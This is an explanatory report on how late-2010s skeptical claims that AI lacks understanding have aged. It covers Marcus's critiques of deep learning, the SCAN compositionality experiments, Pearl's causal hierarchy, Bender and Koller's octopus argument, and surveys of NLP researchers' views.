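# How late-2010s claims that AI lacks understanding have aged

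## AI and its skeptics between 2015 and 2020

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer programs that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in a game. Between 2015 and 2020 these programs improved quickly, and people disagreed sharply about what the improvement meant. Enthusiasts, who publicly promised large advances, expected the same methods to achieve much more. Skeptics, who publicly doubted those promises, replied that the programs understood nothing, could not reason, or would soon stop improving. This report uses both terms without implying that either side was right.

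Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that little unites AI skeptics beyond disbelief that AI will meet people's high expectations. They trace much of the dispute over AI to different ideas about how technology develops over decades. Some of AI's history supported the skeptics. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, published in Scientific American in late 2020, the science writer John Horgan recalled editing a 1984 article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. A slump in funding and confidence followed, known as an "AI winter". When Horgan asked him in the late 1990s how the prediction had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and told Horgan he had a mean streak.

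Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, until quite recently, AI researchers themselves generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way humans do. Many who held that view still expected the systems to get better.

### Networks, weights and benchmarks

Most of the argument was about neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, transforms the sum slightly and passes it to the next layer. A photograph goes in as the brightness values of its pixels, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "bus".

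The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. For each of a very large number of training examples, the program compares its output with the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Nobody writes a rule for what a cat looks like. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

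A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Because the text itself contains the right answer, people don't need to label anything, so developers could train models on a large part of the web. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Scale refers to the number of weights (also called parameters), the amount of training data and the computation used in training.

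Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A good score can mislead if some test items were in the training data (contamination) or if a surface pattern gives the right answer without the ability in question (a shortcut). Mitchell and Krakauer describe a shortcut found in these years. One benchmark presented a short argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. The language model BERT came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When researchers altered the items so that those words no longer helped to predict the answer, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

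### What the systems could do

In 2015 a neural network from Microsoft won the main image-recognition contest, ImageNet. Its five best guesses included the correct label for more than 96% of the test photographs, compared with about 95% for a person who had practiced the task. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

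Advances in language came later. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others and trains efficiently on many processors at once. Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It learned by filling in hidden words in sentences, which makes it a language model in a slightly wider sense than the definition above. With some further training, it did well on many benchmarks of reading and inference.

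OpenAI took the other route and trained transformers to continue a text. It released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), a summary of a workshop held in October 2020, reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and 40 gigabytes of training text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and 570 gigabytes. The two models worked in much the same way. GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs and do a few tasks without specific training, and GPT-3 could also learn many new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt. Workshop participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced the difference.

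### Three senses of understanding

Participants in the same workshop disagreed about what it would mean for GPT-3 to understand anything. Some thought understanding required intentions, or the ability to respond to requests in the real world. Others thought it required a grasp of causes, or reliability on rare but important inputs. One argument was that the question might not matter much, and its example was a player who won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

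Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), clear up part of this confusion with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP reads the answer off a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes it from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. Because the formula ignores air friction, EQUATION gets 76% right on one test and LOOK-UP gets 83%. Anyone judging by the score has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who looks at how the programs work will probably choose EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list.

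Behavioral understanding is answering and acting correctly across the varied situations a concept covers. The variety matters because LOOK-UP fails when asked about a time missing from its table, while EQUATION still answers correctly. A broad enough test therefore favors EQUATION without anyone inspecting the programs. The BERT episode was a failure of behavioral understanding, because the model's performance did not hold up when the test items were changed slightly.

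A system has internal understanding if its inner states track what the text is about and produce its answers. People often describe this as having a world model, an internal representation of objects, places and causes that can be used to predict what happens. Skeptics and their opponents have both used this standard. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, suggesting in 2022 that the ability to learn world models may be what lets people and animals outdo machines. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who concluded in 2023 that language models build world models and so understand the world to some extent.

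Semantic understanding is grasping what words refer to or are used to do. Some people hold that this requires more than text. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, a word that a language model can use although it has never had the sensation. Chen and colleagues discuss a related requirement, that a system's representations must have the right causal history. An image classifier may call a picture "class 949", and that number is tied to strawberries because people chose photographs of strawberries to train the classifier. Philosophers disagree about whether a similar causal chain, running through the people who wrote the training text, can connect a language model to the world. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes the inferential relations among words from their reference to things outside language. The word "meaning" covers both, but a model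 could have one without the other.

Chen and colleagues list conscious experience as a further possible requirement. None of the three senses here includes it.

### Four kinds of claim

Skeptical claims also differ in how much of the future they cover, and that decides what could count against them.

People remember the headline of The Next Web's *Why the smartest AI is still dumber than a toddler* (2020), but it is a poor claim to check because it names no task, and the article lowered the comparison to a baby. Further down, the technology site made a much better claim to check, that there was "no robot or AI system that could walk into a strange kitchen" and make a cup of coffee. This is a failure claim, meaning a claim that a named system, or in this case every system of the day, cannot currently do a specific thing. A robot that made the coffee in 2026 would not show that the claim was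 wrong in January 2020.

A limit claim is bolder than a failure claim because it holds that a method will not produce understanding however far anyone extends it. In mid-2020, MIT Technology Review made one in the subheading of *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which said that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence." The article supported this largely with failure claims, among them that the model's glaring mistakes showed "a total lack of common sense." Readers can easily miss the step from "this system fails" to "this approach leads nowhere" when an article makes both claims. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more careful limit claim in the Next Web article, that deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic reasoning (explicit rules and symbols) before machines can understand. Later systems can count against a limit claim,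 although people may disagree about whether those systems still use the same method.

An in-principle claim follows from what a word such as "meaning" or "thought" is taken to require, so a better test score cannot refute it. Pure examples are rare in the press. Horgan came close in Scientific American, writing of machines that "They will always remain mere machines," but he then called this a guess and a hope, so he was not deriving it from a definition. The academic version has an argument behind it, which Mitchell and Krakauer summarize as the claim that predicting words teaches a system the form of language but not its meaning.

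A dated forecast states that something will or will not happen by a given year. Horgan's article cites one from the enthusiasts' side, a Price Waterhouse estimate that "by 2030 AI will boost global economic output by more than $15 trillion." That year has not yet arrived. Some skeptics also made dated forecasts, most thoroughly the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published a long list at the start of 2018. In 1984 Hayes-Roth said only "soon," and much of what people said about AI between 2015 and 2020 was no more precise.

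### Which claims count

The claims examined below are public, dated and attributed to named people, and come from 2015 to 2020. Later statements by the same people serve only to show whether they stood by a claim, narrowed it or dropped it. The 2020 cutoff excludes some famous claims, even very clear ones about AI's limits. In 2022, for example, Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote that a system that learns from language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even with training "until the heat death of the universe."

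Well-known quotations are not a fair sample of what skeptics said about AI. People still quote sweeping claims years after they failed, but mostly forget modest claims that held up. In July 2020 Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, wrote of GPT-3 that it "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes." He was right, but hardly anyone cites this as a successful judgment about AI. Headlines make the sample less fair because they tend to be blunter than the people they report on. The share of well-known quotations that proved wrong is therefore weak evidence of how often skeptics in general were wrong.

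There is some evidence that prominent voices mislead even insiders about what their colleagues believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They asked whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, and how many colleagues respondents thought would agree. The average guess was 47%, but only 17% agreed, the largest gap in the survey.

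### How divided researchers were

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, and their survey is the best measure of how researchers split on understanding. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense." The share rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other non-text data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand language from text alone but that no text-only test could show it.

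Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Although the overall split was even, answers differed widely by region and gender. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, so agreement across the whole field may well have been below half, though this is uncertain because Asian researchers were badly underrepresented.

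The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Two respondents could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-3 and still give opposite answers. The item was also about what some future model could do in principle, so someone who thought GPT-3 understood nothing could consistently agree with the statement.

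Nobody seems to have put the 2022 question to the same population again, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still cites the 2022 result as evidence of current opinion. The closest follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Language models ranked between ants and amoebas on a list of things that might count as intelligent. About 71% of respondents denied that current systems were intelligent, though only about a third ticked understanding as something the systems lacked. Højer and colleagues interpret that last figure as a change since 2022. They may be right, but leaving a box unticked is weaker evidence than agreeing with a statement, and the new question, unlike the 2022 one, was about existing systems.

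Answers also differ by field. In a survey on whether language models *know* things, *Defining Knowledge* (2024) found that 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 55% of the computer scientists and 24% of the philosophers said yes.

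## The view that deep learning lacks concepts, causes and world models

The best-argued reason to doubt that neural networks could understand anything was that they learn only which outputs go with which inputs. On this view, that is different from having a concept of a wall, knowing what a drug does to a patient or keeping track of where someone left the laundry. More data would make networks better at familiar cases but leave them unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

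### Marcus's concerns

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns, nine of them under headings that contain the words "thus far." Most of the list therefore consists of claims about where the networks of 2017 failed. From these failures, he argued that deep learning itself is limited because it has no general way to go beyond its training examples, so anyone who wants human-like intelligence must add something else. Marcus thought deep learning "may well be approaching a wall," but he conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

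A 1997 experiment by Marcus shows the basic problem most clearly. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, so that 1100 (12) should produce 1100. All the training numbers were even. The networks learned to copy them, along with some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Even binary numbers always end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0, and it did the same for odd numbers. A person sees at once that the last digit follows the same rule as the others. In these networks, each output unit had its own weights, so learning to copy the other digits did not teach the network to copy the last one. Adding units and layers did not help.

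Marcus acknowledged that convolution, which reuses the same weights at every place in an image, solves one version of this problem. Transformers also reuse weights at every position in a text. Because researchers kept changing the designs, the experiment is strong evidence against the networks of 1997 but weaker evidence against deep learning in general.

The first concern on the list was how much data deep learning needs. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say whether they have a schmister, but the networks of the day could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands of examples or more. A network that used a new word correctly after one explanation, with no retraining, would have refuted this. GPT-3 came close by learning from examples in its prompt, and language models now routinely use words defined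 in their prompts. They still have to be trained on enormous amounts of text first. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) equated 341 gigabytes of text with roughly 341,000 books, and at that rate GPT-3's training text comes to 570,000 books. Marcus was right about how much data it takes to train a network, but not about what a trained network can then learn quickly.

Marcus's example of shallow transfer was Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. According to a popular video, DeepMind's program had realized that tunneling through the wall was the best strategy. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a newer DeepMind program on slightly altered versions of the game, for example with the paddle at a different height, and it failed. Marcus concluded that such programs had no concept of a wall or a paddle. He cited a similar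 result for language. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

A program that could still play with the paddle moved would have overcome the failure Vicarious reported. Marcus also proposed a harder test, in which a system must get better at one shooting game by learning another that looks completely different. GPT-3's ability to take on new tasks is a kind of transfer, but between text tasks rather than games.

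Marcus had two further concerns, both about language. Sentences are hierarchical, with clauses inside clauses. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record," the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" comes right before the verb. Marcus argued that networks treated sentences as flat sequences and had to rely on poor substitutes for structure, such as a word's position. He also argued that networks could not draw inferences that go beyond the text. His examples included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

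Language models now answer both questions, but the questions have been in print since 2015, so correct answers are weak evidence of understanding. Marcus suggested a better test, in which a system reads an unfamiliar text or watches an arbitrary video and then answers open-ended questions about what the characters want and what will happen if they succeed.

Marcus considered whether networks might get further by predicting the next frame of a video, which requires no human labels, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference." This judgment has aged worse than any of the examples, because language models, which learn the same way by predicting the next word, did make that advance. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that finding ways to get feedback from the data itself was a conceptual leap, and that popular accounts give too much credit to faster hardware and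 larger datasets.

### Networks that could not "jump twice"

The concern about hierarchy led to an unusually clean experiment, reported in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Lake and Baroni noted that a person who learns a new verb, "to dax," immediately understands "dax twice." To test whether networks could do the same, they wrote a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left," for instance, means turn left and then jump.

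They used recurrent networks, the standard design for translation before the transformer. Each network read a command word by word and then wrote out the actions one at a time. They tried 180 variants, training each five times, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
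| All that require up to 22 actions | Those that require 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks could not carry out "jump twice," even though they had seen "jump" thousands of times and had also seen "walk twice," "run twice" and "look twice." The contrast with "turn left" helps to explain why. The networks had seen the action of turning left in many contexts, because it also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left," whereas the action of jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump."

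Lake and Baroni then looked at the vectors that a network used internally to represent each command. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look" and 0.65 to the one for "walk," on a scale where 1 means the same direction. No command had a similarity to "jump" above 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about "twice" to "jump."

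Nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, so the test may seem unfair. To address this, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn the pattern, but gradually, whereas someone who knows the rule needs no examples. Even the successes looked strange, as when one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

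Follow-up work mostly confirmed the result. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found similar failures when all the words were familiar and only the combinations were new. According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), later recurrent networks still scored only 12.5% on the "jump" test, against 100% on the random split. Convolutional networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. The main criticism was of the benchmark, SCAN. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalization it was designed for, and that networks that did well on it could do badly at translating actions back into commands.

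In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn to look for rules if they practiced on many different tasks with similar rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) showed that this works. They trained an ordinary transformer, with no symbolic parts, on a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Each task supplied a few examples and a new command to interpret. The trained network's error rate on SCAN's "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with conventional training. In a separate task with made-up words, people gave the answer that followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%.

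This result is a counterexample to the claim that a neural network cannot combine words systematically unless someone builds symbols into it. But much of the success came from the special training. Swapping the meanings of the words taught the network that verbs are interchangeable, which the 2017 networks had to learn without that help. The retrained network still got every item wrong on SCAN's test of longer sequences, and Lake and Baroni found that it did not automatically handle kinds of generalization it had not been trained on. They thought that systematicity was at least an open question for GPT-4.

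Rothschild, writing in June 2026, still sees room for debate about how well deep learning captures systematic thought, but he has much less patience with an older and broader claim. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this type could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Networks now solve problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, and Rothschild concludes that their opponents seem to have been wrong. Olympiad problems are new each year and require long chains of steps, so the charge of weak inference no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

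### Seeing, doing and imagining

Marcus's concern about causes was that a network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated in the population, but less easily that children's getting older causes both to increase. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning with probabilities, had a mathematical theory of the difference between correlation and causation. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) divides questions into three levels: what one observation reveals about another (seeing), what will happen if someone intervenes (doing), and what would have happened if someone had acted differently (imagining). Data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

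Suppose, for example, that 100 patients are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill, and that doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 72%. For prediction those are the right numbers. If all you know about a patient is that she took the drug, you should expect a worse outcome, because she is probably one of the severe cases. But the drug helps both groups. If doctors gave it to everyone, half the patients would recover at the 90% rate and half at the 50% rate, which makes 70%. If they gave it to nobody, the figure would be 60%. Pearl writes the probability under an intervention with the word "do," and for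 cases like this one the formula is

*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *z*) *P*(*z*),

where *X* is the treatment, *Y* is recovery, and the sum runs over the values of *z*, here mild and severe. The formula is correct only if severity is the one thing that influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.

The table does not show whether that condition holds. Suppose instead that doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin, and that the rows stood for normal and high blood pressure *after* treatment. Then the drug would raise blood pressure and do harm overall, and 58% against 72% would be the correct measure of its effect. The numbers are the same in both cases, and a table with 200 million patients would not distinguish them either. To tell which case is true, someone has to know what causes what, or find out by experiment.

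Even a perfect experiment leaves questions about imagining open, such as whether a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it. Of every 100 severely ill patients, 50 recover if they take the drug and 40 recover if they don't. The drug might rescue 10 and harm nobody, or it might rescue 50 and harm 40 others who would have recovered on their own. A trial would give the same results in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have had an 80% chance of recovering without it in the first case, and no chance in the second.

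### The "curve fitting" charge

In May 2018, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* quoted Pearl's remark that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting." Students fit a curve when they draw a smooth line through a set of measurements. In Pearl's terms, curve fitting stays at the level of seeing, however complicated the curve. People often quote the remark without his next answer, in which he said he was very impressed because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

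Pearl notes that the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche called the same thing "function-fitting." Darwiche contrasted functions with models. For example, a device might use air blown into a balloon to lift a lever. With enough measurements, one can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air, but only a model that includes the balloon can predict what happens if someone pinches it. Darwiche thought the big discovery was how many perception tasks needed only functions. He left open how much further functions would go, and wanted researchers to combine them with models.

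Some skeptics went further than Pearl. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarizes his position as a demand that machines first master causation as well as a three-year-old does, and argues that this would not be enough.

Pearl's mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that it applies to later systems. A blog post, *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), called his charge an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results. Pearl himself says that children learn the effects of interventions by acting. Much of the text used to train language models consists of people reporting experiments and explaining what causes what, so it already contains information from the higher levels. Pearl's result rules out learning the effects of actions from passive observation alone, so it applies to language models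 only if reading about an experiment counts as passive observation in the relevant sense, which is doubtful.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the charge against present-day systems. It says that a model that has seen only associations cannot, as a matter of mathematics, compute the effect of an intervention "without supplementary causal knowledge." That exception may well cover everything a language model has read about causes. The paper adds that any apparent causal reasoning by a model trained only on associations must come from regularities in its training data, not from genuine causal understanding. For such a model, this turns a claim about limits into an in-principle claim that no test result could count against.

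Pearl was more willing to say what would impress him. He wrote that no learning machine of the day could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" A chatbot can discuss that today, but it may be drawing on the large amount people have written about tobacco bans. A fairer test would use an invented case, such as the drug table with a new story, and check whether the answer changes when only the causal story does. Pearl's more demanding test was a robot scientist that plans an experiment and answers an open scientific question. He also expected that in perhaps ten years people would program models of reality into machines, and that machines would form such models themselves only afterwards, but developers of language models skipped the first step.

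### The remedy Marcus proposed

By February 2020 Marcus was arguing against GPT-2. He took its wrong answers to his everyday questions as evidence that it had no model of the situations it described. *The Next Decade in AI* proposes a four-part remedy.

The first is symbols, by which he meant variables and operations on them. The rule *y* = *x* + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, and the copying networks of 1997 had nothing like it. The second is a large store of general knowledge, some of it about causes, such as the fact that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle. The third is a way of reasoning from that knowledge to new cases. The fourth is cognitive models, which are running records of a particular situation. Marcus gives the example of a child left alone at noon with a cookie in a closed jar. Five minutes later the jar is closed and the cookie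 is gone. Anyone can work out that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar, and that the last two steps could have happened in either order.

Marcus's central claim was that systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2," getting some things right without understanding what is going on. He compared waiting for such models to emerge from ever larger collections of text to waiting for a miracle. He had little evidence for the alternative, as he partly admitted. CYC, the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand, began in 1984 and had taken thousands of person-years without compelling results. It could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into formal logic.

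It is hard to say what would refute this position. A network that performed reliably would not refute it, because the network might have developed internal models during training. Marcus recognized this and proposed taking a successful network apart. If its components corresponded to variables and operations on them, the symbolic approach would be partly vindicated, and if none did, it would be refuted. His idea of a hybrid was also broad enough to include Google Search and, because it searched through possible moves, AlphaGo. The claim about waiting for a miracle is easier to test, since finding internal models in a network that had only learned to predict text would refute it.

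### Marcus's report card

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," which restated much of this case. He later graded the article himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, going through 21 statements. He marked twelve "still true," a few with qualifications, and four more as pending or still true. Overall he judged the article "right on the money."

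Only some of these grades can be checked. Marcus's claim that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning can be, at least in principle. So can his comment that driverless cars had seen "still no commercial rollout," which was already wrong, because Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix and San Francisco. Whether AI could reliably read legal documents or give medical advice can be tested only against a stated standard of reliability, which he did not give. He also set no threshold for his statement that deep learning systems "frequently" make stupid errors.

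Other statements could hardly have turned out false. Marcus marked as "still true" his claims that few fields have seen more hype than AI and that the regularities behind scaling "might not hold forever." The truth of his claim that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language depends on which sense of understanding he meant. He graded the article's main thesis, that scaling might not solve the problems he had listed, "Pending/Still true."

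## The view that text alone cannot carry meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They based this argument on the models' training data, unlike Marcus and Pearl, who started from things that networks failed to do.

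Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the argument grew out of disputes on Twitter. One was about using BERT to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Koller suggested turning their side into a peer-reviewed paper to end the dispute, but Bender said the paper did not end it.

### Form, intent and meaning

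Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window. It is always about something outside language, although that can be something abstract, like a bank account, or a situation the speaker has made up. Meaning is the relation between the two:

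*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*.

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of intents, and *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding *e* means working out *i*.

Listeners work out what a speaker means by starting from the conventional meaning, which is whatever stays the same each time people use an expression, and then adding what they know about the situation and the speaker. If someone says that a photographer "asked me to do a Napoleon," the listener has to work out, with little help from a dictionary, that the speaker was asked to pose with a hand inside a coat.

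Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. Given these definitions, their main argument is that the training data contain expressions but no intents or conventional meanings, so nothing in the data shows which expression goes with which meaning. They argue that more text doesn't help, because it lacks intents and meanings too.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy, but it still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

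One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. Small talk goes well because its purpose is mostly social and the replies only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for his experiences and suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't try out the design. But he remembers that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" in reply to similarly worded messages about mangos and nails, so he sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply.

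Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to tell her, and A would notice the deception if she survived long enough.

Bender and Koller also give two plainer examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous, and argue that this is because the training data lack what the tests require.

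### Two claims in one story

The story combines an in-principle claim with a prediction. The claim is that form does not determine meaning, so a learner that has seen only form cannot have learned meaning. The prediction is that O will therefore reveal his lack of understanding when A needs practical help with something new.

The octopus thought experiment descends from John Searle's Chinese room (1980), which makes only the in-principle claim. Searle assumes that a man following rulebooks can answer questions in perfect Chinese and argues that he still doesn't understand a word. Bender and Koller made a riskier claim by predicting that the answers would go wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells the octopus story without that prediction. In its version, A and B might never notice the octopus, but his messages would still have no meaning of their own.

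Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, separated the two claims in an essay, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He quotes Bender as writing, in the online discussion of the paper, that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what O's input lacks. In the same discussion, Koller stood by the prediction that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Michael notes that this prediction is weak because it requires only that the learner would fail some test, so a model could pass many tests without refuting it.

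Bender and Koller connect the two claims by arguing that people always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs." LOOK-UP, the imaginary program that reads its answers from a table, would need to do this, but EQUATION would not, because it computes its answers. Bender and Koller therefore assume that predicting text can produce only tables, an assumption that experiments can test.

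### Bears, sticks and three plus five

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 themselves in December 2019. When they described the bear emergency, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt, in which a character called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice, and printed the first five completions from a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the full model. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, the advice was to place the sticks over one's head, and in a third it was "#YouCanDoIt."

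Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals." Four of the five completions gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM," meaning any language model that learns from text alone.

This was wrong, and GPT-3's results had shown it by the time of the conference in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. In OpenAI's tests, with worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. When OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, it found only 17, so memorized sums cannot explain the result. But GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of five-digit additions right, so it had not fully learned the rule. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites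 later work in which small transformers learned addition, and concludes that nobody understands well what would stop a system from learning about the world through observation alone.

Michael adds that the GPT-2 trials were a poor test. O's task is to imitate B, which is exactly what he has practiced, whereas GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages. One of its wrong sums came in a conversation between Elsa and Olaf, characters from the film *Frozen*. A character in a story can easily get a sum wrong, so the completion is weak evidence of whether the model could have got it right.

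The bear is a harder case to judge. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the same requests in 2020 and got correct sums and, after adjusting the prompt, reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was not very impressed, since Branwen had engineered the prompt carefully and GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on advice about bears. Today's chatbots give sensible answers about both the bear and the catapult without such prompting, but they have also been trained on images, people's ratings of their answers and years of writing about the octopus. GPT-3's sums are therefore better evidence on the claim about pure language models than current chatbots' answers about the bear.

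### Meaning as a role among other concepts

One reply to Bender and Koller is that they left out a kind of meaning that text can carry. Knowing what "aunt" means includes knowing that an aunt is a woman with a niece or nephew. On this view, a word's meaning is at least partly its role among other words, and text is full of evidence about those roles.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense because they present it differently. If meaning is only reference, the octopus has none, but if meaning also includes sense, a language model's internal representations can arguably carry some of it.

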